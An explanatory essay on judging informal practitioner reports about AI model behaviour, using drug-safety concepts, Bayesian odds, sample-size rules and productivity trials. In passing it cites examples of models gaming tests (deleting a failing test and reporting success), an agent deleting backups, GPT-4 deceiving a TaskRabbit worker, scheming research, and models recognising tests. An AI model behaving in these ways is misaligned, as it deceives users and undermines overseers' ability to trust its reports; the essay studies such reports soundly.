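# How alignment research should weigh informal practitioner reports about model behaviour

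## What practitioner reports claim, and the terms used to judge them

A practitioner report is an informal account of how an AI model behaves, written by someone who uses the model or builds products with it and published outside formal research. It might claim that a certain phrase makes a model more careful, that a new version cheats on programming tests, or that quality has dropped since last week. These reports appear in blog posts, forum threads, social media posts, company notes and issue trackers, which are public lists where users log a program's faults. Material that has not gone through formal academic publication is called grey literature. The term describes only how the material was published, not how good the evidence is, so it covers both a developer's account of a fault, written with access to its own server records, and an anonymous complaint with no example attached.

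Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Its main concern is misalignment, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities against what people intend or value, or against accepted norms. Researchers look for such behaviour by running test suites, which are fixed collections of tasks, often before a model's release. These suites cover far fewer situations than arise once the model is in use. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, and that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use in open-ended settings. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so a behaviour may be absent from test results because the model recognised the test.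 For both reasons, the first person to see a new behaviour may well be a user with no research training and no experimental controls.

### Models, prompts and products

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can generate, translate or summarise text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input, called the prompt, into an output. In a commercial product, the prompt usually includes a system prompt as well as the user's message. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company running the product places before the message, and the user does not normally see it. A prompting intervention is a change to any part of the prompt that aims to change the model's behaviour.

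Two people who send the same prompt to the same model can get different answers. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software makes a weighted random draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this draw. When temperature is zero, the software should always take the most likely token instead of drawing at random. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of each answer from different text, so the two answers can end up very different.

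Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation in practice. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, which vary in size with traffic. The batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round as they calculate, a different order can give a very slightly different sum. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent output. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the resulting shifts across several chips, batch sizes and models. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

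Small shifts can add up to large differences in test scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on one test suite moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. A practitioner who saw two such runs could sincerely report an improvement or a decline even though nobody had changed anything.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A company can change the rest of the system without changing a model's weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such a case in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In the spring of 2026 users complained that Claude Code, its programming tool, had become worse. The company traced the complaints to a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering,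 a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from a session, and a new line in the system prompt that began with an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that none of this changed the weights. A user who wrote at the time that "the model has got worse" could have noticed a real decline but wrongly attributed it to the model. Users can also miss a change to the model itself. Providers may put new weights behind an unchanged name, according to *Stochastic CHAOS*, and users who think they are comparing two prompts may then be comparing two models.

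### Four kinds of claim

A single post often mixes several statements that need quite different evidence. The examples in quotation marks here are invented.

An *existence claim* is a claim that a model did something at least once, such as "I asked it to fix a failing test, and it deleted the test and told me everything passed." A complete log of the session, with the system prompt and the model version, can come close to proving such a claim. A rerun in which the model behaves well is only weak evidence against it. If the model deletes the test in one session out of a hundred, twenty reruns will all miss the deletion about 80% of the time. Reading the log is a better way to challenge the claim, because it may show that an earlier message asked for the deletion.

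A *rate claim* concerns how often a model does something, or whether one version does it more than another. An example is "The new version cheats on tests far more than the old one." For this to be true, a larger share of the new version's sessions must contain cheating, on comparable tasks and under one definition of cheating. A collection of examples cannot establish that without what epidemiologists call a denominator, which here is the number of sessions in which the model could have cheated. Suppose users post twelve cases from the new version and three from the old. If the twelve come from 4,000 sessions and the three from 500, the rates are 0.3% and 0.6%, so the old version cheats more often. People who post examples rarely know these totals, and the public sees only the cases that someone chose to post.

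"Tell it that a colleague will review the code and it stops cutting corners" is an *effect claim*, a claim that an intervention causes a change in behaviour. It is true only if the model behaves differently with the added sentence than it would have without it. Testing this means running both prompts many times on the same tasks and the same model version, ideally with the answers marked by someone who doesn't know which prompt produced them. The practitioner usually has only the runs with the sentence and a memory of earlier work, and any improvement may be due to clearer requests or easier tasks in the same week. Even a real effect may be limited to one model or one kind of task, so the claim needs a stated scope before anyone can test it.

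A *cause claim* instead starts from a change that the practitioner has noticed and offers an explanation, such as "Answers get worse every afternoon because the company is throttling it to save money." This example combines a rate claim (answers are worse in the afternoon), a mechanism (the company cuts the computation behind each answer at busy hours) and a motive (saving money), and it is true only if all three hold. Users can check the rate claim with reruns at different times of day, but checking the mechanism and the motive depends largely on records that only the company holds.

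Users can correctly report a change in a model's behaviour without knowing its cause. In September 2025 Anthropic confirmed that the quality of Claude's responses had dropped intermittently since August. In the statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, it blamed three infrastructure bugs and denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If that is right, anyone who blamed throttling had seen a real decline but explained it wrongly. Outsiders, though, have little means of checking the company's account. In the spring 2026 episode, Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort, and said it did so because long waits made the program appear frozen. A user who complained that the company had made the tool reason less to save money would have been right about the change but would have gone beyond the evidence about the motive.

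### Terms from medicine

Drug regulators have spent decades working out how to handle informal reports. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, became systematic in the 1960s after the thalidomide disaster (Blackburn, Heaton and colleagues, 2025, *CIOMS cumulative glossary with a focus on pharmacovigilance*). Much of the field's vocabulary fits practitioner reports well.

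A *case report* is a published clinical account of one patient or a few patients. Its writers have usually examined the patient and argue for a diagnosis. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices* (2024) defines a *spontaneous report* as an unsolicited communication from a health professional or consumer to a company, regulator or similar body that describes a suspected reaction to a medicine and does not come from a study or organised data collection. Most practitioner reports resemble spontaneous reports, except that their writers post them in public instead of sending them to an authority. EMA asks for at least an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspect medicine. A post saying only "it got so much dumber today" would not meet equivalent criteria, since it identifies neither a conversation nor a model version.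 EMA also recognises that press coverage or a warning letter can stimulate reporting, so a surge in reports may reflect publicity, as can also happen after a complaint about a model spreads on social media.

Reports are a *signal* when they suggest a new possible causal link strongly enough to justify checking. The threshold is deliberately low. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) works with the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects. Its *What is a signal?* describes a signal as essentially a hypothesis, typically generated from more than one report.

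One way to check a suspected cause is to remove it and then bring it back. In drug safety, *withdrawal* (also called dechallenge) means stopping the drug to see whether the problem fades, and *rechallenge* means giving it again to see whether the problem returns. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) ranks a positive rechallenge, in which the problem returns, among the strongest types of evidence for a causal link. Recovery after withdrawal is weaker evidence, because some conditions come and go by themselves.

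Even a positive rechallenge can mislead. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes depressive symptoms that eased when a patient stopped taking the diabetes drug and returned when the patient restarted it. The case report rates the link "probable" but calls the rechallenge supportive rather than confirmatory. The drug has a half-life of about a week, so roughly a quarter of it would still have been in the patient's body after a two-week break.

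The equivalent for a prompt is to delete a sentence, rerun the task, then restore the sentence and run it again. Anthropic did the withdrawal half of this when it removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt to measure the impact of each. Blackburn and colleagues cite guidance that allows intentional rechallenge only when the patient is likely to benefit, whereas a practitioner can usually repeat the cycle fifty times easily and without harming anyone. Repetition is also necessary, because a model's output varies by chance much as a fluctuating illness does. If the practitioner deletes the sentence partway through a conversation, the earlier exchanges remain in the prompt and can keep shaping the answers, like a drug that remains in the body after the patient stops taking it. Each run should therefore start in a fresh session.

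### Untested, unconfirmed and false

Suppose practitioners post 200 reports in a month, and researchers test 20 of them and find support for 12. The *follow-up rate*, the share of initial reports that a more rigorous study later tested, whatever its result, is 10%. The *confirmation rate*, the share of initial reports that later evidence supported, is 6%. The other 94% includes 8 reports that failed a test and 180 that were never tested, so the confirmation rate doesn't show how many reports were wrong. The 60% success rate among tested reports may not apply to the untested ones, because researchers tend to pick reports that look promising or alarming. A low confirmation rate, in medicine or in AI, is therefore hard to interpret without the follow-up rate.

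European drug regulators build this distinction into their procedures. The EMA calls a signal "non-validated" when the documents available at the time contain too little evidence to warrant further analysis. It calls a signal "refuted" only after a further assessment has found that a causal association cannot be established "at that point in time". A "confirmed" signal, in the EMA's terms, is one that its risk committee should investigate further, which does not imply that the drug caused anything. In ordinary use, and in the term "confirmation rate", "confirmed" means that later evidence has supported the claim.

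An untested practitioner report is likewise an open question, but researchers don't have time to treat all such questions equally. They can ignore a report, rerun it in a few minutes, study it formally over weeks, or act on it before proof arrives. Pharmacovigilance has a category for cases that call for early action. Blackburn and colleagues list "designated medical events", rare, serious harms that are often caused by drugs, such as liver failure and anaphylaxis, for which one to three reports are enough to raise an alarm. Similarly, a credible log of a model erasing a user's backups might justify tightening permissions immediately, before anyone knows how often it happens. A claim that polite prompts produce better poems can wait, perhaps indefinitely. Most reports fall in between, and it is hard to decide which to ignore, rerun, study or act on from the little information they contain.

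## How far one report should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If a practitioner report is three times as likely to appear when its claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds of the claim by three. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The same report would raise a probability of one in a thousand only to about three in a thousand. A report that is equally likely to appear either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change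 the belief, however detailed or sincere it is.

Several reports justify multiplying several ratios only if they are independent. Ten posts that repeat one person's experience carry the weight of one.

### What selective posting does to the odds

Suppose a thousand people each add a useless phrase to a prompt and try it on one task. Answers vary by chance, so half of the people see an improvement. If 5% of those 500 post about it and nobody posts a failure, the public sees 25 favourable posts and no unfavourable ones.

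Now suppose the phrase works, and raises the chance of an improvement from 50% to 55%. The expected number of posts rises only to 27.5. The chance of seeing exactly 27 posts is 7.72% if the phrase works and 7.16% if it is useless. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, which moves a 20% belief to 21%. If all thousand people had published their results, and 550 had reported an improvement, the ratio would have been about 150 and the belief would have risen to 97%. Selective posting hides nearly all the information in the trials.

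Even 1.08 is too high for a reader who doesn't know that a thousand people tried the phrase and that 5% of the successful ones posted. If the posting rate were 5.5%, a useless phrase would produce 27.5 posts, as many as a working phrase produces at 5%. A reader who sees just one post learns even less, because with a thousand people trying the phrase, at least one favourable post is almost certain whether or not it works.

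*How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) measured this kind of distortion in Amazon reviews of a diet book. Among reviewers who had followed the diet for about six months, 93% reported losing at least 10 kg, while 27% of participants in a clinical trial of the same diet lost that much. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, since people who give up a diet early never write a six-month review. Fake reviews are a less likely explanation, because the distortion stayed about the same size throughout 16 years of reviews.

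The same paper proves that selective reporting can give a worse treatment the better reputation. In its example, the good treatment helps three quarters of patients and leaves the rest unchanged, and all of them report. The poor treatment leaves some patients badly off, but they don't report, so every visible report describes an improvement. Similarly, a phrase that turned disastrous answers into mediocre ones could attract lukewarm posts, while a phrase that didn't fix the disastrous answers attracted only praise, because the users who got them didn't post. Complaints about models are probably skewed the other way, since users whose sessions went normally have little reason to post.

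### One transcript and the rate behind it

One report can greatly raise the probability that a behaviour ever occurs. A log of a model deleting a test would rarely exist if the model never deleted tests, so the likelihood ratio is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the ratio for a reproduced finding as 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive. If forgery or misreading would produce such a log 1% of the time, the ratio is 100, and a 20% belief rises to 96%.

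The log has to include the context of the behaviour, such as the prompts and any human help. The report released with GPT-4 contains one of the best-known anecdotes in alignment research. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. The story is therefore reasonable evidence that the model produced a deceptive message, but much weaker evidence that it devised the plan.

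A single report, even with a complete log, is almost no evidence of how often a behaviour occurs. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about 1,000 times daily, and one that occurs once in 1,000 will appear about 100,000 times. Someone is likely to post an example in either case, so the post barely favours one rate over the other.

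Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same gap from the developer's side. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. When they sampled many answers to the same query, they found that many queries had a small chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, including queries that the model nearly always refused. They used the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst query in a larger set would be. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases involving misuse.

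A single rerun without the reported failure is weak evidence against the report. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model from Google still failed about 5.5% of the time when the researchers repeated fixed prompts at temperature zero. The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of incidents under three definitions of failure, by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Over a million queries, that would add 61,000 incidents under the broad definition and none under the strict one, which counts only harmful answers.

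A series of clean runs puts an upper limit on how often a behaviour is likely to occur. If the behaviour has probability *p* per run, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no complications, for series of more than 30 patients. Zero occurrences in 300 runs gives an upper limit of about 1%. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs.

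Similar runs provide less evidence than independent ones. For prompts in families of ten variants, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family, Kaur calculates that the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1.9, so the 300 runs are worth roughly 160 independent ones. The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can lead to poor predictions and decisions later, and recommend using whatever is already known about the likely rate. A team that read "below 1%" as "1%" would expect 10,000 failures in a million conversations, when the true number might be ten.

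Whether one failure is evidence for a higher or a lower failure rate can depend on the number of runs. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. A tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Exactly one failure is therefore evidence for the *lower* rate, by about 7 to 1. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to 1. When a practitioner posts one failure without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the rate.

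### How many runs a comparison needs

Rate claims and effect claims require a comparison between two sets of runs, called arms. For a yes-or-no outcome, a simple approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, proposed it as a formula that statisticians could memorise. It assumes a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference and detects a real difference of size *d* 80% of the time. The 16 comes from those two choices: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7.

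Suppose a phrase cuts a model's cheating rate from 20% to 10%. With an average rate of 0.15 and a difference of 0.10, detecting the drop takes about 204 runs per arm. The MRC CBU table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 201. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, so detecting a 3-point change in a success rate near 60% takes about 4,300 runs per arm. Rare behaviours also require large samples. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires 4,670 prompts per arm.

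| Change in rate | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 12 |
| 10% to 30% | 64 |
| 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| 3 points, near 60% | about 4,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |

A practitioner who tries a phrase a dozen times can reliably detect a change from 20% to 80% in how often a behaviour occurs, but few smaller changes. People who claim that a phrase makes a model "a bit more careful" usually had almost no chance of measuring such a small difference.

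Better designs reduce the number of runs needed. Some tasks are hard under either prompt, and comparing the two prompts task by task removes that shared variation. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third. Averaging several answers to each question also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging it away can let a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller. The tasks still need to vary, because 4,300 runs of one task would measure the phrase's effect only on that task.

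Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model can always get a question right that it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly 40% of the time. In one of his examples, this triples the variation between questions.

### Why the first reported effect is usually too large

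The sample-size rule assumes that someone tests one idea once. If a person tests twenty useless phrases, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here. Such corrections matter in formal testing too. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction. Practitioners collectively try far more than twenty phrases, and readers can't make this correction because they don't know how many were tried.

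Picking the best of several results also overstates how good it is, an effect known as the winner's curse. A phrase wins partly on merit and partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to new tasks. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the software kept the best if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score on the selection questions overstated this accuracy by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 of them, and by 1 to 5 points when there were 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposed changes, depending on the setting, were real improvements.

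A practitioner who tries several wordings on a handful of tasks and posts the best one follows the same procedure by hand. The remedy is to score both the old and the new prompt on fresh tasks. Hu and Tang found that scoring on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Estimates of real effects are inflated in the same way. In *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, Ioannidis (2008) simulated many studies of a true effect and kept only those that reached statistical significance. One of his cases corresponds to an intervention that raises a rate from 30% to about 35%. Among studies with 50 participants per group, the typical significant result was equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 54%, compared with about 36% among studies with 1,000 per group. A small study of a small effect can reach significance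 only when chance makes the effect look larger, so the small studies that people hear about overstate it.

This exaggeration can also make the follow-up too small. By the sample-size rule, a researcher who believed in the rise to 54% would plan about 70 runs per arm, but detecting the true effect would take about 1,400. The follow-up would probably miss the effect, and readers might wrongly conclude that it didn't exist.

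Loose definitions leave still more room for exaggeration. Ioannidis analysed one simulated dataset in different ways, changing which participants to include, which variables to adjust for and how to classify 2% of the observations. The resulting odds ratios (the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other) ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. "More careful" is vaguer than most medical outcomes, and a practitioner who decides what it means after reading the answers has at least as much freedom. But exaggeration nearly disappears when an effect is so large that even a small study will reliably detect it.

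### When an anecdote is strong evidence

Defenders of anecdotes rely on effects of that kind. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested that the mother block the other nostril and blow into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had not moved for 720 ten-second periods. If half a removal is counted for those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, the rate of removal was 1,440 times higher during the treatment than before it. Glasziou and colleagues propose that an effect is very probably real when this rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of a chance result is below 1%.

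Greenberg and Travis M. (2025), in *When Anecdotes Provide Strong Evidence*, make a similar argument with likelihood ratios. They say that one story can be strong evidence that a treatment worked if the report is accurate, the problem was long-standing, other remedies had already failed, nothing else relevant changed, and the improvement was quick, lasting and large enough to notice. Such a story would be very unlikely if the treatment did nothing, but they acknowledge that very few stories meet all of these conditions.

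Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, relies too heavily on striking examples. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected many such moments without asking how often apt combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded all the exchanges between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers publish examples together with how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

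Selective posting weakens even the bead story. The chance of a cure coinciding with a treatment by luck is about 1 in 720, but if 720 parents had tried useless manoeuvres, we would expect one success, and that parent would be the one to talk about it. Glasziou and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to report successes. The story is still convincing because air pressure is a plausible mechanism and a later series of cases recorded 15 successes in 19 children. A strong anecdote proves at best that a treatment *can* work, so the first case alone could not have shown whether the technique works 80% of the time or 20%.

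A single report about a model can be strong evidence. Suppose a developer's program crashes whenever the model adds a greeting before its data, which it has done in 50 runs out of 50. The developer adds one sentence to the prompt, and the greeting disappears in ten runs out of ten. By the rule of three, the model previously left out the greeting at most about 6% of the time. If the sentence had no effect, the chance of ten omissions in a row would be less than one in a trillion, too small for selective posting to explain. The main rival explanation is that the provider changed the model at the same time, which the developer can rule out by restoring the old prompt and seeing the greeting return.

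Most prompting advice concerns smaller effects. A phrase that halves a 20% rate of cheating has a rate ratio of 2, and the behaviour varies from run to run both before and after the phrase is added. Glasziou and colleagues note that hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, two treatments for which non-randomised evidence badly misled doctors, also had ratios of about 2. Critics are right to distrust anecdotes about effects of that size, and anecdotes about rates of any size. The essay *what bayesianism taught me* accepts that anecdotes are evidence but calls them "filtered evidence", and the filtering weakens claims that a behaviour exists or has changed almost completely much less than it weakens claims about a modest difference.

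### When a check is worth its cost

A report too weak to believe may still be worth checking. To a first approximation, a check pays for itself if

*probability the claim is true × chance the check detects it × benefit of finding out > cost of the check*

Suppose someone reports that a programming agent sometimes deletes backups, and a company that uses the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that this happens in its own set-up. If the fault exists, finding it early would save an expected $100,000. Reading the log and rerunning the task would cost $300 and would detect a real fault 80% of the time. The expected benefit of checking is $1,600, so the company should check, as it should at any probability above about 0.4%.

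A tip that is said to raise a success rate of about 60% by 3 points might have a 20% chance of being true and be worth $1,000 to the team if it is. A proper test would need about 8,600 runs across both arms, costing $860 at 10 cents each, for an expected benefit of $160. The tip is not worth testing, even though it is ten times more likely to be true than the backup report.

The formula leaves out losses from false alarms, which a fuller calculation would subtract. It also applies only if the result of checking could change a decision. If the company plans to restrict the agent's access to its backups anyway, it gains little by checking first.

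The more severe the reported behaviour, the stronger the reason to check the report and the more evidence is needed to dismiss it. Kaur derives this from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, the tester needs evidence that favours safety by 100 to 1. If an unsafe model would cause harm in 1% of runs and a safe one in 0.5%, 915 runs without harm provide that evidence. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000 runs, more than most teams would do.

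For rare, severe behaviours, choosing a more revealing check is therefore better than running a general test more times. A procedure might bring out the behaviour 90% of the time in a model with the fault and 10% of the time in a model without it. By Kaur's calculation, one clean result from that procedure provides as much evidence that the fault is absent as about 4,400 clean prompts from a general test for a harm that occurs once in a thousand. The reporter's own prompt, files and settings are the obvious place to look for such a procedure.

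How often sound models show the behaviour matters as much as how often faulty ones do. If a procedure brings out the behaviour in 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, seeing it raises the odds that the model is faulty ninefold. If the procedure brings it out in 85% of sound models instead, the odds rise by only about 6%. A prompt that tells the model to reach its goal by any means may well produce the behaviour in most sound models too, so a tester should also run it on a model believed to be sound, or remove that instruction and see whether the behaviour remains.

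## How accurately practitioners judge models

The likelihood ratio of a practitioner report depends partly on how reliably its writer notices real changes in a model and how often they see changes that aren't there. Researchers have asked practitioners how they test models, and have compared people's beliefs about AI tools with measurements. Only the comparisons can show how accurate the beliefs were, but the accounts of testing help explain the errors.

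### How practitioners test models

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. They found that 82% had tested a model informally, which practitioners call "vibe-testing", and that 86% of those who answered the question had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores on standard benchmarks suggested. The sample is not typical of users. Nearly half called themselves AI experts, 92% used AI tools daily, and people who enjoy testing models were probably more likely to respond. The survey also did not check respondents' impressions, so the 86% shows only that people perceive a mismatch.

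About 74% of respondents say they try tasks from their own work and 65% compare the outputs of different models, but only 39% rerun the same prompt to see whether the answer is stable. About half improvise their tests, and 10% keep a consistent set of tests. Improvised tests make it hard to tell whether a model did better because it is a better model or because the tasks were easier.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They kept only reports that named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective judgement, so the collection can't show how many posts contain a concrete test. It does show what testers pay attention to, such as clarity, tone and how hard a model is to steer.

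Product teams often start judging a model with "vibe checks". For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in fields including healthcare, law and education, most of whom built products on other companies' models. Twelve began with vibe checks, but only three could explain at all clearly what they did in one. The designer of a creative-writing assistant used a more structured method, running similar prompts for different fictional characters and entering marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet, but the marks were still a matter of taste.

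Before the current generation of models, Zhou and colleagues expected better metrics to end the reliance on reading outputs by hand. But van der Maden and colleagues argue that this reliance may be a necessary adaptation, because models answer unpredictably and many products have no single correct answer to score against. The interviews support the claim that teams find these checks useful, but they don't show that the checks are accurate, because nobody compared the practitioners' verdicts with an independent measure.

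### Why testers prefer different models

Two practitioners can post opposite verdicts on the same pair of models without either being mistaken. Itzhak and colleagues studied this with an automated version of vibe-testing. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of what that person asks for and values, then rewrites programming problems from a benchmark in that person's voice. Two models answer each problem, and software tests their code. If only one answer is correct, it wins. If both or neither are correct, other language models compare the answers on qualities such as clarity, weighted by the user's priorities.

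The researchers invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. One original problem was a one-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the rewritten versions, the beginner also asked for an explanation before each block of code and some small experiments to try, while the advanced developer asked for only the finished code and a very brief note.

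The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, on one benchmark. The neutral rewordings added nothing about the user.

| User | Original prompts | Neutral rewordings | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The criteria alone made a large difference. On the original prompts, which were the same for every user, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the time by the beginner's criteria and 91% by the advanced developer's. Itzhak and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 was often concise while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. The personalised prompts reversed the beginner's preference, presumably because GPT-5.1 also explains its code when asked. They did not change every result, however. For the beginner, Qwen3-32B beat the smaller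 Qwen3-14B 54% of the time with either set of prompts.

The weakest part of the study is its judges, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B both helped to judge their own contest. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that model judges ranked their own answers to medical questions about 1.24 places too high, even when the answers weren't labelled by model. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor the much smaller Gemma-3-4B judged the contest between them, and the beginner's personalised prompts still raised Gemini's win rate from 48% to 93%.

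It is less clear whether real users would agree with the judges. Six graduate students agreed with them 89% of the time on answers to the original prompts. On personalised prompts, the students judged only eight comparisons, and agreement was too low to support a conclusion. The study still gives good reason to distrust a post that calls one model "better" without describing the writer's tasks and priorities, because readers with other priorities might find the other model better.

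### Believed and measured speed-up

One randomised trial directly compared what practitioners believed about AI tools with what happened. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

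The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after completing 246 tasks they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measured times came from the programmers' own reports on each task, so their records contradicted their overall impression of whether AI made them faster or slower. They could easily miss this because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. They were still fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

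Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking outputs or idle. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. Becker and colleagues did not establish this explanation, and they warn against generalising from 16 people working on large, mature projects they knew unusually well.

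The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, which collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the trial missed many of the cases in which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models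 do speed developers up but that this trial design is now unreliable. The new figures also don't show whether developers have become better at judging their own speed-up.

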